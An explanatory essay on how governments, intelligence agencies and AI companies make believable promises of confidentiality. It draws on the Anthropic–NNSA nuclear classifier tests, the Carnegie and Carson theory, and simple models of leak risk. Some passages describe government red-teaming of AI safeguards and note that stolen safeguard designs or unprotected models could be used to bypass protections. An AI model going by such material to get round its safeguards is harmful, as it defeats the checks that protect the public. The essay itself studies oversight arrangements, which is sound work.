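# Trust and credible promises of confidentiality between governments, intelligence agencies and AI companies

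## The secrets at stake and who holds them

Assessing the danger of an AI model often requires information that several organisations hold separately and would rather not show each other. A company has the model, an intelligence agency has evidence of what a hostile state is building, and a weapons laboratory has facts that would help someone make a bomb. Under a confidentiality arrangement, one of them gives a secret to another body for an agreed purpose, and the recipient promises not to pass it on. The arrangement works only if the organisation sharing the secret believes that promise. Such arrangements are older than AI, and much of what people know about them comes from arms control, war crimes trials and intelligence sharing.

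A nuclear case illustrates most of the difficulties. In February 2024 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, began a formal partnership with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Energy Department that maintains the country's nuclear weapons. Anthropic wanted to know whether Claude could help someone build such a weapon. Its staff could not easily find out alone, because a tester needs to know the right answers to recognise a dangerous one, and those answers are state secrets. The NNSA had the answers but no access to the inside of a leading AI company. According to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024), NNSA experts began trying to draw dangerous information out of Claude 3 Sonnet that April, and Anthropic believed that nobody had used a frontier model (one of the most capable of its day) in a top secret environment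 before.

Those tests showed the NNSA how Claude behaved, but Anthropic still needed a defence it could run itself. Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI* describes how the two sides built one. After a year of testing, NNSA staff listed signs that separate a worrying conversation about weapons from a harmless one about reactors, medicine or policy, and wrote the list at a classification level that Anthropic's team could read. Anthropic turned the list into a classifier, an AI system that sorts conversations by type. To protect its users' data, Anthropic tested the classifier without showing the NNSA real conversations. It generated hundreds of invented prompts from NNSA examples, ran them through the classifier and sent the scores back for the NNSA to compare with the expected labels. The classifier caught 94.8% of the weapons queries and flagged none of the harmless ones.

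That is a good result, but about one weapons query in twenty still got through, and the test conversations were cleaner than real ones. When events in the Middle East led people to discuss nuclear weapons, the classifier wrongly flagged some of their chats. Anthropic had to clear them with a second step that summarises several flagged conversations together. Outsiders can check very little of this. In the February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic wrote that it runs no nuclear tests of its own, that the NNSA gives it only high-level metrics and guidance, and that it does not publish the results.

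### Providers, third parties and those who rely on them

Such an arrangement has three roles. The provider is the state, agency or company that hands over a secret. The third party receives the secret and promises to protect it while using it for an agreed purpose. Other people then rely on the third party's findings without seeing the evidence.

Carnegie and Carson's *Secrets in Global Governance* describes a case in which different bodies filled each role. In the 1990s the international tribunal for war crimes in the former Yugoslavia needed evidence that only national intelligence agencies had. The United States was the provider. The prosecutor's office was the third party, and it won American trust by setting up procedures for guarding confidential material. Judges, other governments and the public relied on the results, including the indictment of the Serbian leader Slobodan Milošević.

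The roles overlap more in the nuclear case. Anthropic provides a model and the NNSA tests it, so the NNSA is the third party for the company's secrets. But the NNSA also provides the nuclear knowledge, and Anthropic promises to protect the list of signs. No independent body stands between them. Claude's users and the general public rely on both and have to take the findings largely on trust.

Providers want as little as possible disclosed, while those who rely on the findings want enough detail to believe them. Redacting the sensitive parts doesn't reliably satisfy both. Carnegie and Carson point out that states and firms have motives to lie, so a claim without its evidence may persuade nobody, which is one side of what they call the disclosure dilemma.

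### What agencies protect

Carnegie and Carson count information as sensitive if spreading it widely would let others change their behaviour in ways that hurt whoever disclosed it, a harm they call the adaptation cost. The definition is useful because it focuses on who would adapt and how fast, and implies that information needs little protection if nobody can adapt to it.

Intelligence agencies worry most about protecting their sources and methods, the people and techniques they use to obtain information. A photograph may be sensitive mainly because it proves that a camera was overhead. During the Yugoslav wars, Germany released photographs taken by drones. This alerted Serbian leaders, who went back to the killing sites and destroyed mass graves to scatter the evidence. The people who exploit this kind of secret are usually the agency's own targets, and they can act within days.

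How long such a secret keeps its value depends on what it is. The position of an army unit may be stale within a week, while the name of an informant can get someone killed decades later. American declassification rules give a rough guide. Under Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in 2009, most historically valuable classified records are declassified automatically after 25 years. The order allowed exceptions, but only a few kinds of information, chiefly the identities of human sources and the key design concepts of weapons of mass destruction, could stay classified past 50 years as a matter of course.

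Knowledge of nuclear weapons stays useful because physics does not change, and a bomb design that worked in 1945 would work today. Those likely to exploit it are states without nuclear weapons and, less plausibly, terrorist groups. The US Atomic Energy Act puts information about the design and manufacture of nuclear weapons into a separate category, Restricted Data, and the government has long read the Act as covering such information from the moment it exists, whoever produces it. On that reading, an AI company could hold Restricted Data that no official gave it, because its model generated it. Private firms are also already involved in storing and processing this material, as NNSA (2026) announced a cloud computing environment for Secret-level Restricted Data that it had set up with Amazon Web Services.

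### What AI companies protect

A company's most valuable secret is normally its model weights, the numbers learned in training that make up the model. Anyone who copies them can run the model on other computers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 shows why stolen weights are a safety problem as well as a commercial one. The two products have identical weights. The public gets Fable, which has extra safeguards that block dangerous work in biology and hacking, and vetted users get Mythos, which has fewer. A thief would get the model without those extra safeguards, and Anthropic judged that the underlying model could meaningfully help a person with basic technical training to make a known chemical or biological weapon.

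How quickly weights lose value therefore depends on what a thief wants them for. Rival companies and foreign governments would want them in order to catch up, and for that purpose weights become outdated within a year or two as better models appear. Claude 3 Sonnet, the model the NNSA first tested, would be worth very little to a competitor now. But a stolen model stays as capable as it was on the day of the theft, so in the hands of someone who wants to do harm, it becomes less dangerous only as defences improve.

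Training methods are harder to guard because they can be simple enough to explain in a conversation. Staff remember them when they change employers, and California, where many leading AI companies have offices, generally refuses to enforce contracts that stop people from joining a competitor. A method keeps its value until rivals discover it independently or someone publishes it. With so many competitors, that probably takes months more often than years, though outsiders have little data on this.

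An unreleased model's capabilities are a different kind of secret. If they leaked, competitors could adjust their plans, investors could trade on the news, and hostile states would learn what to steal. Most of the commercial reason for secrecy ends when the model is released. Pistillo and Stix (2024) argue in *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing* that governments need to know before release. They want companies to report early signs of dangerous abilities as soon as internal tests reveal them. The government institutes that receive the reports would classify them or mark them as controlled if necessary, which would make a trade secret more like a state secret.

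Some security flaws are in other people's software, and others are in an AI company's own safeguards. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of software flaws and could also work out how to exploit them. Criminals and intelligence agencies can use such a flaw immediately, but it becomes less valuable as the owners of affected machines install a fix, which some never do. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* shows how much a company may have to reveal to have its safeguards tested. Anthropic gave the American and British government testers unprotected versions of its models, the design of its safeguards, a record of known vulnerabilities and live scores from its classifiers. Anyone who stole this material could use it to get around the safeguards. The published version of Anthropic's *AI Safety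 Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) leaves out details that could help attackers, along with proprietary information and unfinished analysis.

User data differs from all of these because the secrets belong to the users. People tell chatbots about their illnesses, marriages and legal troubles. Blackmailers, advertisers, police forces and foreign spies could all use this information, and a medical history does not go out of date when a new model appears. A company has much less right to risk its customers' confidences for the sake of a safety test than to risk its own trade secrets. That is why Anthropic and the NNSA invented conversations instead of using real ones.

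### Classification, clearance and contracts

Governments protect secrets by classifying information and limiting who can see it. Officials classify information according to the damage its release would do. The 2009 order uses three levels: Confidential for damage to national security, Secret for serious damage and Top Secret for exceptionally grave damage. A security clearance makes a person eligible to see information up to a given level, and it follows an investigation into things like debts, foreign contacts and criminal record. Under the rule of need to know, even a cleared person sees only what the task requires, so an analyst with a Top Secret clearance who works on Korea is not entitled to read about agents in Iran.

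AI companies have no legal equivalent, but some have built their own version. Pistillo and Stix write that, as of late 2024, Anthropic's rule for its reports on what a model can do gave ordinary staff a summary with the most sensitive parts removed and a smaller group a nearly complete text.

Companies usually protect information they share with each other or with outside testers through a non-disclosure agreement, a contract in which the recipient promises to keep specified information private and use it only for stated purposes. If the recipient breaks that promise, the other party can sue. Americans with security clearances sign such agreements too, and courts enforce them. Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer, published a book without submitting it for review. The book stayed in print, but in 1980 the Supreme Court let the government collect his earnings from it, even though the government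 did not argue that it contained classified information.

A US official who leaks a company's trade secrets faces dismissal and at most one year in prison under the Trade Secrets Act, compared with up to ten years per count for leaking defence secrets under the Espionage Act. Companies have reason to consider this difference when deciding what to show government testers.

### How a promise of secrecy fails

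A recipient can break its promise without leaking anything, by using the secret for a purpose the provider never agreed to. For example, government testers given an unprotected model to measure its hacking ability could pass it to colleagues who break into foreign networks. The White House's June 2026 executive order on testing powerful models, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, calls for limits on use as well as disclosure, presumably to address this kind of risk.

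The worry is reasonable even where the testers are honest, because a company that gives secrets to one government office has to consider what another office might do with them after a dispute. In February 2026, the Trump administration ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology after the company refused to drop its ban on using Claude for fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance (O'Brien and Toropin 2026, *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech*). As a result, the Energy Department, the NNSA's parent, was reviewing all its Anthropic contracts (Salem 2026, *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*). A federal judge in San Francisco later ordered the government to lift the ban, but the Pentagon maintained that its own ban still stood (Deccan Chronicle, *Pentagon Says Its Anthropic Ban Is On, Despite Lutnick Remarks*). None of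 these reports suggests that anyone misused what the nuclear testers had learned.

Leaks and thefts are the more familiar failure. An employee may disclose or sell a secret, or a hacker may steal it. Each additional holder is another place it can be stolen from, including those who receive it for safety checks. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) warn in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that checking whether states obey rules on AI could itself compromise sensitive information and concentrate it in a few hands.

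Good security doesn't protect secrets when a court or legislature orders their holder to disclose them, even if the holder wants to keep them confidential. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, used to tell users that it would erase deleted chats within 30 days. In May 2025 a federal magistrate judge, hearing a copyright suit by The New York Times and other publishers, ordered the company to keep chat logs it would otherwise have destroyed, and OpenAI objected but complied.

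Government bodies can also be forced to disclose secrets. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the White House announced it had finished its framework for testing AI models but would not disclose the contents or who had seen them. By early September federal agencies were facing a lawsuit over the framework, according to *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* (Hale, 2026). The US Freedom of Information Act lets agencies withhold classified material and trade secrets from the public, though a judge may review whether an agency's claim is valid. The Act gives them no right to withhold anything from Congress. A third party can therefore promise to resist a disclosure order, but it can't honestly promise that no order will succeed unless the law already protects the information.

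### Why providers cannot count on repair

Unlike a stolen painting, a stolen secret cannot be given back, because anyone who has read or copied it still has it after a court has ruled, the thief has gone to prison and the third party has apologised. The provider can sometimes make the secret worthless by changing a password, repairing a flaw or pulling an agent out of a country. Nobody can do that for a bomb design or a medical history, and for model weights the best available response is to prepare for what the thief may do with them.

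The provider may also never learn that its secret was copied, because copying leaves the original in place. A competent thief uses the secret quietly, and a rival company that suddenly adopts a clever training method can say that its own researchers thought of it. When a secret surfaces, several organisations may have held it, and each can blame the others. US prosecutors charged the Google engineer Linwei Ding in 2024 with taking more than 500 confidential files about the company's AI computing systems. According to the indictment, Ding began in May 2022 by pasting the material into a notes application on a work laptop and uploading it as PDF files, and Google did not discover the copying until late 2023.

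The atomic bomb project had a worse case in Klaus Fuchs, a physicist in the British team at Los Alamos who had passed his vetting and had a real need to know. In 1945 Fuchs gave a Soviet courier a detailed description of the plutonium bomb, and in August 1949 the Soviet Union tested a close copy. Investigators identified him only that year, after American codebreakers had read old Soviet cables. Prosecutors could not produce the cables in court without revealing that the Americans had broken the code, so they depended on a confession, which Fuchs gave in January 1950. By then the codebreakers' secret was also lost, because in 1949 they had entrusted it to Kim Philby, a British intelligence officer who was working for Moscow.

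## What makes a promise of secrecy believable

A provider can't take back a secret once it has shared it, so it has to decide in advance whether to trust the recipient. The political scientists Carnegie and Carson have the most developed theory of how providers decide. They start with a government that has information about a breach of international rules and must weigh the adaptation cost of revealing it against the incrimination benefit, which is the political gain from getting a rival punished or clearing its own name.

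A government faces a disclosure dilemma only when the benefit of revealing information and the harm from others exploiting it are both substantial. It stays silent if it has nothing to gain, and publishes the information if nobody can exploit it. Revealing some secrets that look sensitive would do little harm. For example, a country may learn that a satellite is watching its nuclear site but lack the money to move the work underground, or a collection method may be about to leak anyway.

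During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the United States published photographs of Soviet missiles in Cuba, which won it support at home and showed that Moscow had broken a pledge. But the CIA complained in a memo of March 1963 that the Soviets had learned from the publicity "exactly what mistakes to avoid in the future". In 1978 American officials had clear signs that Pakistan was misleading them about a secret nuclear weapons programme. They recognised that publicity would help other countries put pressure on Pakistan, but they withheld the information.

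Disclosure can do even more harm when it exposes a tool that depends on secrecy, because the tool can quickly become unusable and others can exploit it. Carnegie, in *The Trump administration is revealing U.S. intelligence operations*, gives the example of press reports that the United States had hacked into Russia's power grid.

One compromise is scrubbing, the intelligence officers' term for publishing a conclusion without the sensitive parts. Scrubbing makes the claim harder to believe and often removes the only useful part. A trade dispute may depend on one company's balance sheet, and peacekeepers who hear that somebody broke a ceasefire can't investigate without knowing where and when. In a dispute with the European Union over shipbuilding subsidies, South Korea refused to reveal what its shipyards paid for their inputs, saying that competitors would benefit. The EU could not tell whether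 South Korea was protecting its firms or hiding a violation.

Sharing intelligence only with friendly governments doesn't solve the problem either, because they are usually not the ones who need persuading. Carnegie and Carson note that the United States might trust Britain and Australia with raw intelligence about a nuclear programme, but may need the votes of Ghana and Estonia to do anything about the programme.

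### How a third party helps

Carnegie and Carson argue that an international organisation can offer a third option by taking in the secret, checking it and publishing only its conclusions. To do this, it must be able to keep secrets and have a reputation for judging evidence fairly.

Receiving and protecting a secret takes fairly ordinary measures: labels for different levels of sensitivity, locks and encryption, a list of staff who may see the material, and penalties for disclosing it. The scale varies widely. An intelligence briefing for a few senior officials may require one safe, while a trade dispute can involve thousands of pages that lawyers, judges and economists all need to read.

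The practitioners Carnegie and Carson interviewed said leaks were rare. They credited office cultures that reward discretion, small and specialised staffs, and providers who show their material only to a few named people. Their testimony is useful, but officials have reasons to speak well of their own security and can't count leaks they didn't notice.

One interviewee admitted that member states expected a few governments known for hacking to get into some of the organisation's systems. States used the systems anyway, because they still kept the information from nearly everyone else. Carnegie and Carson conclude that secrecy need not be perfect, since a provider will share whenever the benefit exceeds the remaining risk. That risk depends heavily on who gets in. A trade ministry worried about a competing shipyard may not care that a foreign spy agency can read its files, but an AI company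 worried about a foreign state stealing its model weights would care very much, because the few governments able to break in are the ones it fears.

The second stage is to check the information, because providers usually have an interest in the outcome. In February 2003 Colin Powell, the American secretary of state, presented intelligence about Iraqi weapons to the UN Security Council, and much of it turned out to be false. Carson, interviewed for the University of Chicago's *When governments share their secrets and when they don't*, recalls the speech as a kind of theatre. An organisation's experts can examine such material in private and compare it with what they know from other sources. Rejecting some of it also makes the organisation more credible, because others have no reason to trust the judgment of one that accepts every tip.

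Finally, the organisation publishes its conclusions. It may write a full report for a few readers and a redacted one for everybody else. If it has inspectors, it can do better by using the secret as a tip and collecting its own evidence. It can then publish that evidence without showing the original photograph or identifying the informant.

### Evidence from four fields

Carnegie and Carson found that almost half of a sample of 106 international organisations had some process for handling confidential information. The International Monetary Fund, for example, uses three levels of classification for sensitive banking documents.

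To find out whether confidentiality changes what providers do, one study compared their behaviour before and after an organisation strengthened or weakened its protections, in each of four fields.

| Field | Third party | Sign that providers shared more | Sign that cooperation improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | Intelligence passed to the agency | Fewer suspected facilities |
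| Trade | World Trade Organization (WTO) | Redactions in published rulings | More trade in industries with sensitive information |
| War crimes | Tribunals for the former Yugoslavia and Rwanda | American intelligence passed to the tribunals | More indictments and arrests |
| Foreign investment | World Bank's investment dispute centre | Redactions and the share of documents made public | More foreign investment |

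*Nuclear Proliferation* (Carnegie and Carson 2020) covers 14 countries with suspected nuclear weapons programmes, including Iraq, North Korea and South Africa, mostly from the 1970s onwards. It reports that governments shared more intelligence after the IAEA improved its protection of secrets, and that the number of suspected facilities fell. An earlier version of the argument appeared in a political science journal as *The Disclosure Dilemma* (Carnegie and Carson 2019).

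But the IAEA's reforms came in the early 1990s, just as the Cold War ended. Governments that had armed or protected rival camps had more reason to cooperate, and South Africa gave up its bombs for reasons that had little to do with how the IAEA stored documents. Carnegie and Carson consider the end of the Cold War as a rival explanation, but with only 14 countries and one main turning point, no statistical method could separate the two causes cleanly. The increase in intelligence sharing is probably better evidence for the theory than the decline in facilities, because confidentiality affects it more directly.

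In a 1998 trade dispute, Brazil accused Canada of illegally subsidising its aircraft industry, and Canada held back much of the information that could have helped its defence. The WTO later developed stricter confidentiality procedures, and the dispute between Boeing and Airbus was the turning point. Carnegie and Carson (2020), in *International Trade*, found that the reforms led governments to provide more sensitive information and that they increased trade in the industries concerned.

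They measured sharing by counting redactions. This is a sensible measure, since a blacked-out passage in a ruling shows that a party gave the judges something it would not give the public. But redactions may also increase because officials black out more of the same material. The disputes with extra protection are also unlikely to be typical. Graham Cook of the WTO explains in *Confidentiality and Transparency in the WTO's Party-Centric Dispute Settlement System* (2018) that the disputing governments largely determine whether the adjudicators adopt additional procedures for business secrets. Governments with the most to hide presumably ask for them most often, so some of the extra redactions would have appeared under any rules.

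In the war crimes study, Carnegie and Carson found that the tribunals' confidentiality protections led the United States to share considerable intelligence, but only when it had a political interest in the prosecution. They also found that arrests and indictments increased.

#### The investment tribunals

Foreign companies that accuse a government of seizing or ruining their investments often take the case to the International Centre for Settlement of Investment Disputes, part of the World Bank Group. Its arbitrators may need to see a company's contracts, costs and plans. This is the least clear of the four tests because its two versions describe opposite reforms.

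In their 2018 draft, Carnegie and Carson wrote that leaks and a crisis of legitimacy had led the centre to weaken its confidentiality system. In that version, the case tests the theory in reverse, since less protection should lead to less sharing. Carnegie and Carson (2020), in *Foreign Direct Investment*, instead describe reforms that safeguarded sensitive information and report that both sharing and investment rose. Either result would fit the theory, but the two accounts can't both be right about the same change in the rules.

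It is also uncertain how much the reforms changed in practice. Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *The Social Cost of Secrecy in International Investment Arbitration* (2015) previewed research by Emilie Hafner-Burton, David Victor and a co-author, who found that the centre's transparency reforms had not led to a general decline in secrecy. Companies and governments can, for example, settle before judgment, which leaves no award to publish. Secrecy also varies from case to case because, according to ICSID, as the centre is known, many modern treaties specify how open the proceedings must be, while older ones often don't mention the subject. If parties could still keep what they wanted secret, the reforms can't easily explain a change in investment.

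The four studies make it plausible that better protection leads to more secrets being shared, with the strongest support coming from trade and nuclear intelligence. They give much weaker evidence that the extra information made governments behave better. A reviewer of the book, in *Briefly Noted* (2021), also wanted to know how the confidentiality systems differed, what they cost and which worked best, all of which anyone designing a new institution would need to know.

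### When a provider will share

A small model can show how the parts of the theory fit together. All the numbers here are illustrative. Suppose that a provider would gain B from sharing a secret and lose A if it became widely known, and that p is the chance of such exposure. Sharing is then worthwhile if

B > p × A

With a benefit of 20 and an adaptation cost of 100, the provider should share if doing so raises the risk of exposure by less than 20 percentage points. Only the added risk counts, because the provider's own staff could leak the secret anyway.

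The risk depends partly on how many people have access. If each of n people has a 0.5% chance of leaking the secret in a given year, and they act independently, the chance that at least one of them leaks it is

p = 1 − 0.995^n

The risk is about 5% for 10 people and about 39% for 100. To keep it below 20%, at most 44 people may have access.

The number of people who can have access falls quickly the longer a secret stays dangerous. Ten people who know something for ten years create as much risk as 100 people who know it for one year. If the benefit stays at 20 and the secret remains dangerous for a decade, only four people can have access. A fairly large staff can therefore know army positions that will be out of date next week, but not an informant's name.

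Real leaks aren't independent, and hackers can steal a secret without help from an insider. Suppose there is also a 10% chance each year that someone breaks into the server where the third party keeps the secret. The provider can then accept only 23 readers instead of 44. If the chance of a break-in is 20% or more, the provider shouldn't share at all, however carefully the third party chooses its staff. An organisation with trustworthy staff may therefore receive very little if its computers are insecure.

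In the model, scrubbing that halves the loss from adaptation raises the acceptable risk from 20% to 40%, and the limit from 44 readers to 101. But if the cuts also halve the benefit, because the remaining text persuades fewer people, the limit returns to 44.

### Why the recipient's incentives change

So far we have assumed that the third party is honest and leaks secrets only by accident. It might also break its promise on purpose, and economists have studied why such promises are hard to believe.

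In 1962 the economist Kenneth Arrow described a paradox in the market for information. Buyers can't judge what information is worth until they have seen it, but by then they no longer need to pay for it. Inventors face this problem when they look for funding, because venture capital firms commonly refuse to sign non-disclosure agreements before hearing a pitch. The inventor has to reveal the idea to people who are free to use it.

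A third party solves part of this problem by examining the secret and telling everyone else what it is worth without revealing it. But the provider still has to show the secret to the third party. The third party is then in the position of Arrow's buyer, because it already has what it wanted and gains only the provider's continued goodwill by keeping its promise.

Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott gave a general account of this problem in 1977. The plan that is best for a government to announce may no longer be best when it has to carry the plan out. In one of their examples, a government promises inventors a patent monopoly to encourage them to invent, but once the invention exists, the public would be better off if everyone could copy it. Inventors who foresee this won't rely on a bare promise. An AI company has the same reason not to rely on a government office's bare promise to use an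 unreleased model only for safety tests.

A party usually makes its promise believable by giving up some of its freedom. Thomas Schelling observed in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that the right to be sued is valuable to a company because it lets the company make promises that others will believe. Many international organisations are at a disadvantage here because treaties generally protect them from lawsuits in national courts, so a company whose secrets they misused might have no one to sue.

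### When a recipient keeps its word

The recipient's choice can go into the model too. Suppose that it could gain g by misusing the secret, for example by passing a company's methods to a national champion. With probability d, somebody catches it. It then pays a penalty P, and providers stop sharing with it. If continued sharing is worth V a year and the recipient gives each following year δ times the weight of the year before, the lost future is worth δV + δ²V + δ³V and so on, which adds up to δV/(1 − δ). The recipient keeps its word if

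g ≤ d × (P + δV/(1 − δ))

Suppose sharing is worth 10 a year to the recipient, the penalty for cheating is 10 and the discount factor δ is 0.9. A recipient that is caught loses future sharing worth 90, or nine years' value, plus the penalty, for a total of 100. If the chance of detection is 0.5, the expected loss from cheating is 50, so the recipient turns down a gain of 40. If the chance is 0.3, the expected loss is only 30, so it cheats. The chance of detection must be at least 0.4 to keep the recipient honest.

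Suppose that δ is 0.6, which could describe a government that expects to lose office soon or an agency whose ministers may abolish it. The future is then worth only 15, and getting caught costs 25. At a detection rate of one half, the expected cost is 12.5, far below the gain of 40. Even certain detection would not deter a breach, because the cost of 25 would still be less than the gain.

Officials can be sincere and still be unable to bind their successors, so a provider has to ask how long the people making the promise expect to stay in their posts. The Trump administration's dispute with Anthropic showed how fast relations between a company and a government can change.

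The formula assumes that the recipient has one set of interests, but an organisation's director may care about its reputation for decades to come while a junior employee with debts cares about next month. For the promise to be believable, both must find cheating unattractive. The threat of prison may deter the employee, but it does little to deter a government that orders its staff to misuse the secret, because the government also decides whom to prosecute.

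### Ways to strengthen the promise

The most direct remedy is a larger penalty. In the example with the short-lived government and a one-half chance of detection, the penalty would have to rise from 10 to 65. To raise it, the government could deposit money with an independent body that pays the provider after a proven breach, or sign a contract that lets the provider sue. American officials who leak trade secrets face at most one year in prison, which is a fairly weak penalty, especially if a competitor would pay millions for the material.

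Reputation deters breaches more strongly when providers tell each other about them. If three providers each bring the recipient 10 a year and all of them would leave after one breach, the future value it would lose at a δ of 0.9 rises from 90 to 270. The recipient then resists a gain of 40 even with a detection rate of 0.3. In 1990, the economists Paul Milgrom, Douglass North and Barry Weingast described a medieval version in which private judges at trade fairs kept track of merchants who had cheated, so a merchant who cheated one stranger lost business with many others.

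Intelligence agencies and AI companies are unlikely to be so forthcoming, because reporting a breach means admitting that they lost a secret, and sometimes that the secret existed. A provider may also be unable to punish a breach by leaving, for example when the law requires a company to submit its models to one particular office. In that case, V drops out of the calculation.

Detection matters most because the probability of detecting a breach, d, multiplies both the penalty and the value of the relationship. A third party can record who opens each file and give each reader a slightly different copy, so that a leaked page can be traced to its source. These methods work well against leaks to newspapers, but not against an engineer who reads about a training method and later has a similar idea, perhaps without realising where it came from. When d is close to zero, raising the penalty or the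 value of the relationship hardly helps.

Restricting access makes a leak less likely and the leaker easier to identify, since investigators have fewer suspects. But it also means that fewer experts check the evidence. A panel of four may miss an error that a panel of 40 would have caught, and outsiders must rely on what only four people tell them about the result.

A provider can also hand over a secret in pieces. If the recipient could gain only 10 from each piece, even the short-lived government in the example would keep its word, because it would lose 12.5 on average by cheating. But this works only if the earlier pieces lose their value before the later ones arrive. Otherwise the recipient can wait until it has them all and then cheat.

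The most reliable remedy is for the third party never to hold the secret. A third party can't leak or misuse what it doesn't have, so its intentions matter much less. Anthropic and the NNSA did this on a small scale when they tested a classifier on invented conversations and exchanged only the scores. But the provider then controls more of the process, and the third party has to make sure the answer it receives is about the right thing.

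### Selective disclosure

Carnegie and Carson themselves raise the most serious objection to their solution. Confidentiality lets states share secrets but doesn't oblige them to. States can turn the "spigot" of information on and off, as Carnegie and Carson put it, and so influence who comes under scrutiny. Only a few countries have large intelligence services, so most of this power goes to states that are already powerful. Outsiders generally can't tell when a state is using this power, because they don't know what it has withheld.

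The United States shares more intelligence with the IAEA than any other country. According to *Briefly Noted*, this has led the agency to look harder at countries like Iran than at American allies such as Pakistan. The comparison exaggerates the effect somewhat, because the IAEA would have paid more attention to Iran even without American help. Iran has signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty and must declare all its nuclear material to inspectors, while Pakistan never joined and lets inspectors into only some of its civilian sites.

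Rwanda may be a clearer case. The UN tribunal for the 1994 genocide never indicted a member of the Rwandan Patriotic Front, the rebel army that ended the killing and took power, although human rights investigators had documented massacres by its troops. The new government was an American ally, but it also controlled the tribunal's access to witnesses and crime scenes, so intelligence was probably only one of several reasons no Front member was indicted.

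States may also keep quiet about violations for reasons unrelated to friendship. Carnegie and Carson's *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare* argues that publicising violations can weaken a rule by showing how many countries break it and by making those countries' neighbours feel less safe. Governments that enforce the rules therefore choose carefully which violations to reveal.

Carnegie and Carson have two main replies. The first is that an organisation can analyse evidence fairly even if the supply is lopsided, as a court can try a defendant fairly when the police have failed to arrest others. This is true, but a court that only ever tried one side's enemies would soon lose its reputation. The second is that outsiders rarely learn who supplied what, which protects the organisation's standing. This is less reassuring, because that standing could collapse if outsiders found out.

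The Carnegie Endowment (2012) warned that the IAEA's technical and political credibility would suffer if it did not vet outside information rigorously and handle it carefully. Such information had become central to the agency's work, and someone had leaked a graph to the Associated Press.

A better defence of confidentiality is that the alternative is selective too. Without a trusted third party, powerful states still choose what to publish, as the United States did over Cuba and Iraq, and no neutral body checks it first. A confidential channel lets experts reject bad evidence and brings some real violations to light. But it also means that a neutral organisation declares the provider's chosen targets guilty, which is more convincing than an accusation from the United States. Whether the trade-off is worthwhile depends on how much the third party can find out for itself and whether it hears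 from providers with different allies.

Governments rarely let international organisations collect secrets independently, because they regard intelligence as a core part of sovereignty and worry that an organisation with such powers would use them against its own members. Companies have less choice because, as Carnegie and Carson note, a state can demand documents from firms on its territory. No comparable authority can make an intelligence agency open its files, but a government could require every AI company to submit the same test results for every model, instead of letting each company decide which ones to share.

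## Sharing on condition that the source keeps control

Nobody can compel an intelligence agency to open its files, so an agency that shares information can set conditions. The most common is originator control, under which the supplier of information decides who else may see or use it, even after others have copies. British officials call this the control principle. It includes the third-party rule, which forbids the recipient to pass the information to anyone outside the original exchange without the supplier's consent. "Third party" here means any outsider, not a trusted body that takes in secrets.

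A source that can limit who reads its information has more reason to share it, but only if the recipient keeps its promise and the recipient's own courts allow it to do so.

### How a controlled document travels

American intelligence agencies put the marking ORCON, short for originator control, on documents whose circulation they want to supervise. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Application of Dissemination Controls* requires agencies to decide case by case whether to use the marking, and allows it only on classified information that other markings would not protect well enough. A typical reason is that readers could work out the source and the target could then take countermeasures. The agency must also separate details about the source from the substance of the report, for example with a tearline, below which it prints a version that more people may read.

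Suppose the CIA sends the FBI a marked report about a smuggler. The FBI's intelligence staff may show it to colleagues and headquarters staff who have clearance and a need to know. But they need the CIA's advance agreement to open an investigation or make an arrest based on it. If an analyst draws on it in a new report, that report may go only to people who were allowed to see the original.

To pass the report to another agency, the FBI fills in a request form that names every proposed recipient and use and explains why the recipient needs the information. The CIA must review the request within three days and should normally decide within seven. If the matter is urgent, such as a planned arrest, the CIA has 24 hours. If lives are in danger and the FBI needs an answer in less than eight hours, it can treat the case as an emergency under a separate rule. If the CIA refuses, it must give written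 reasons, and the FBI can appeal to the Director of National Intelligence.

The deadlines and the appeal exist because control slows people down, sometimes dangerously. For the same reason, the United States has partly reversed the default inside its own government. Agencies used to need the originator's approval before passing on any classified document. Under a regulation reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Sharing other-agency classified information*, they may now pass newer documents to other American agencies with suitable access, unless the originator has marked the documents as needing approval.

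Many American documents carry the marking NOFORN, which bars foreign nationals, including those from allied countries, from reading them. Corbett and Danoy (2022), in *Beyond NOFORN*, urged American agencies to lift this restriction for British, Canadian, Australian and New Zealand officers who work inside those agencies. At the time, an allied officer could work on the same problem as American colleagues in the same office and be unable to read part of the file.

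### What governments put in writing

Governments that regularly exchange secrets write these conditions into agreements. The Council of the European Union's *Agreement between the European Union and the government of the United States* (2007) begins by matching the two sides' classification levels, so that each knows how to treat the other's documents. The recipient must protect the material at least as well as the releasing side does. It needs the releasing side's prior written approval to use the material for a new purpose, disclose it further or give it to a contractor. Only the releasing side may lower the classification, and rank or clearance alone does not entitle anyone to access.

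The two sides also check each other's security. Before any exchange, their security authorities must agree that the recipient can protect the material, and afterwards each side may send staff to see how the other stores it. Statewatch (2012), a civil liberties group, reports that the agreement came into force on 30 April 2007 but began to operate only after a letter of 26 July confirmed that the United States could protect EU secrets.

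If the recipient loses a secret, it must tell the other side, investigate, and report what it has done to prevent another loss. The agreement provides no court, arbitrator or compensation, and the parties may settle disputes only by consulting each other. An FBI official who disagrees with the CIA can appeal to someone above both agencies, but the EU and the United States have no shared authority to appeal to. Either side can leave with 90 days' notice, but it must keep protecting what it has already received. Because a breach carries no formal penalty, the promise depends on the value of future exchanges and on the recipient's willingness to report its own losses.

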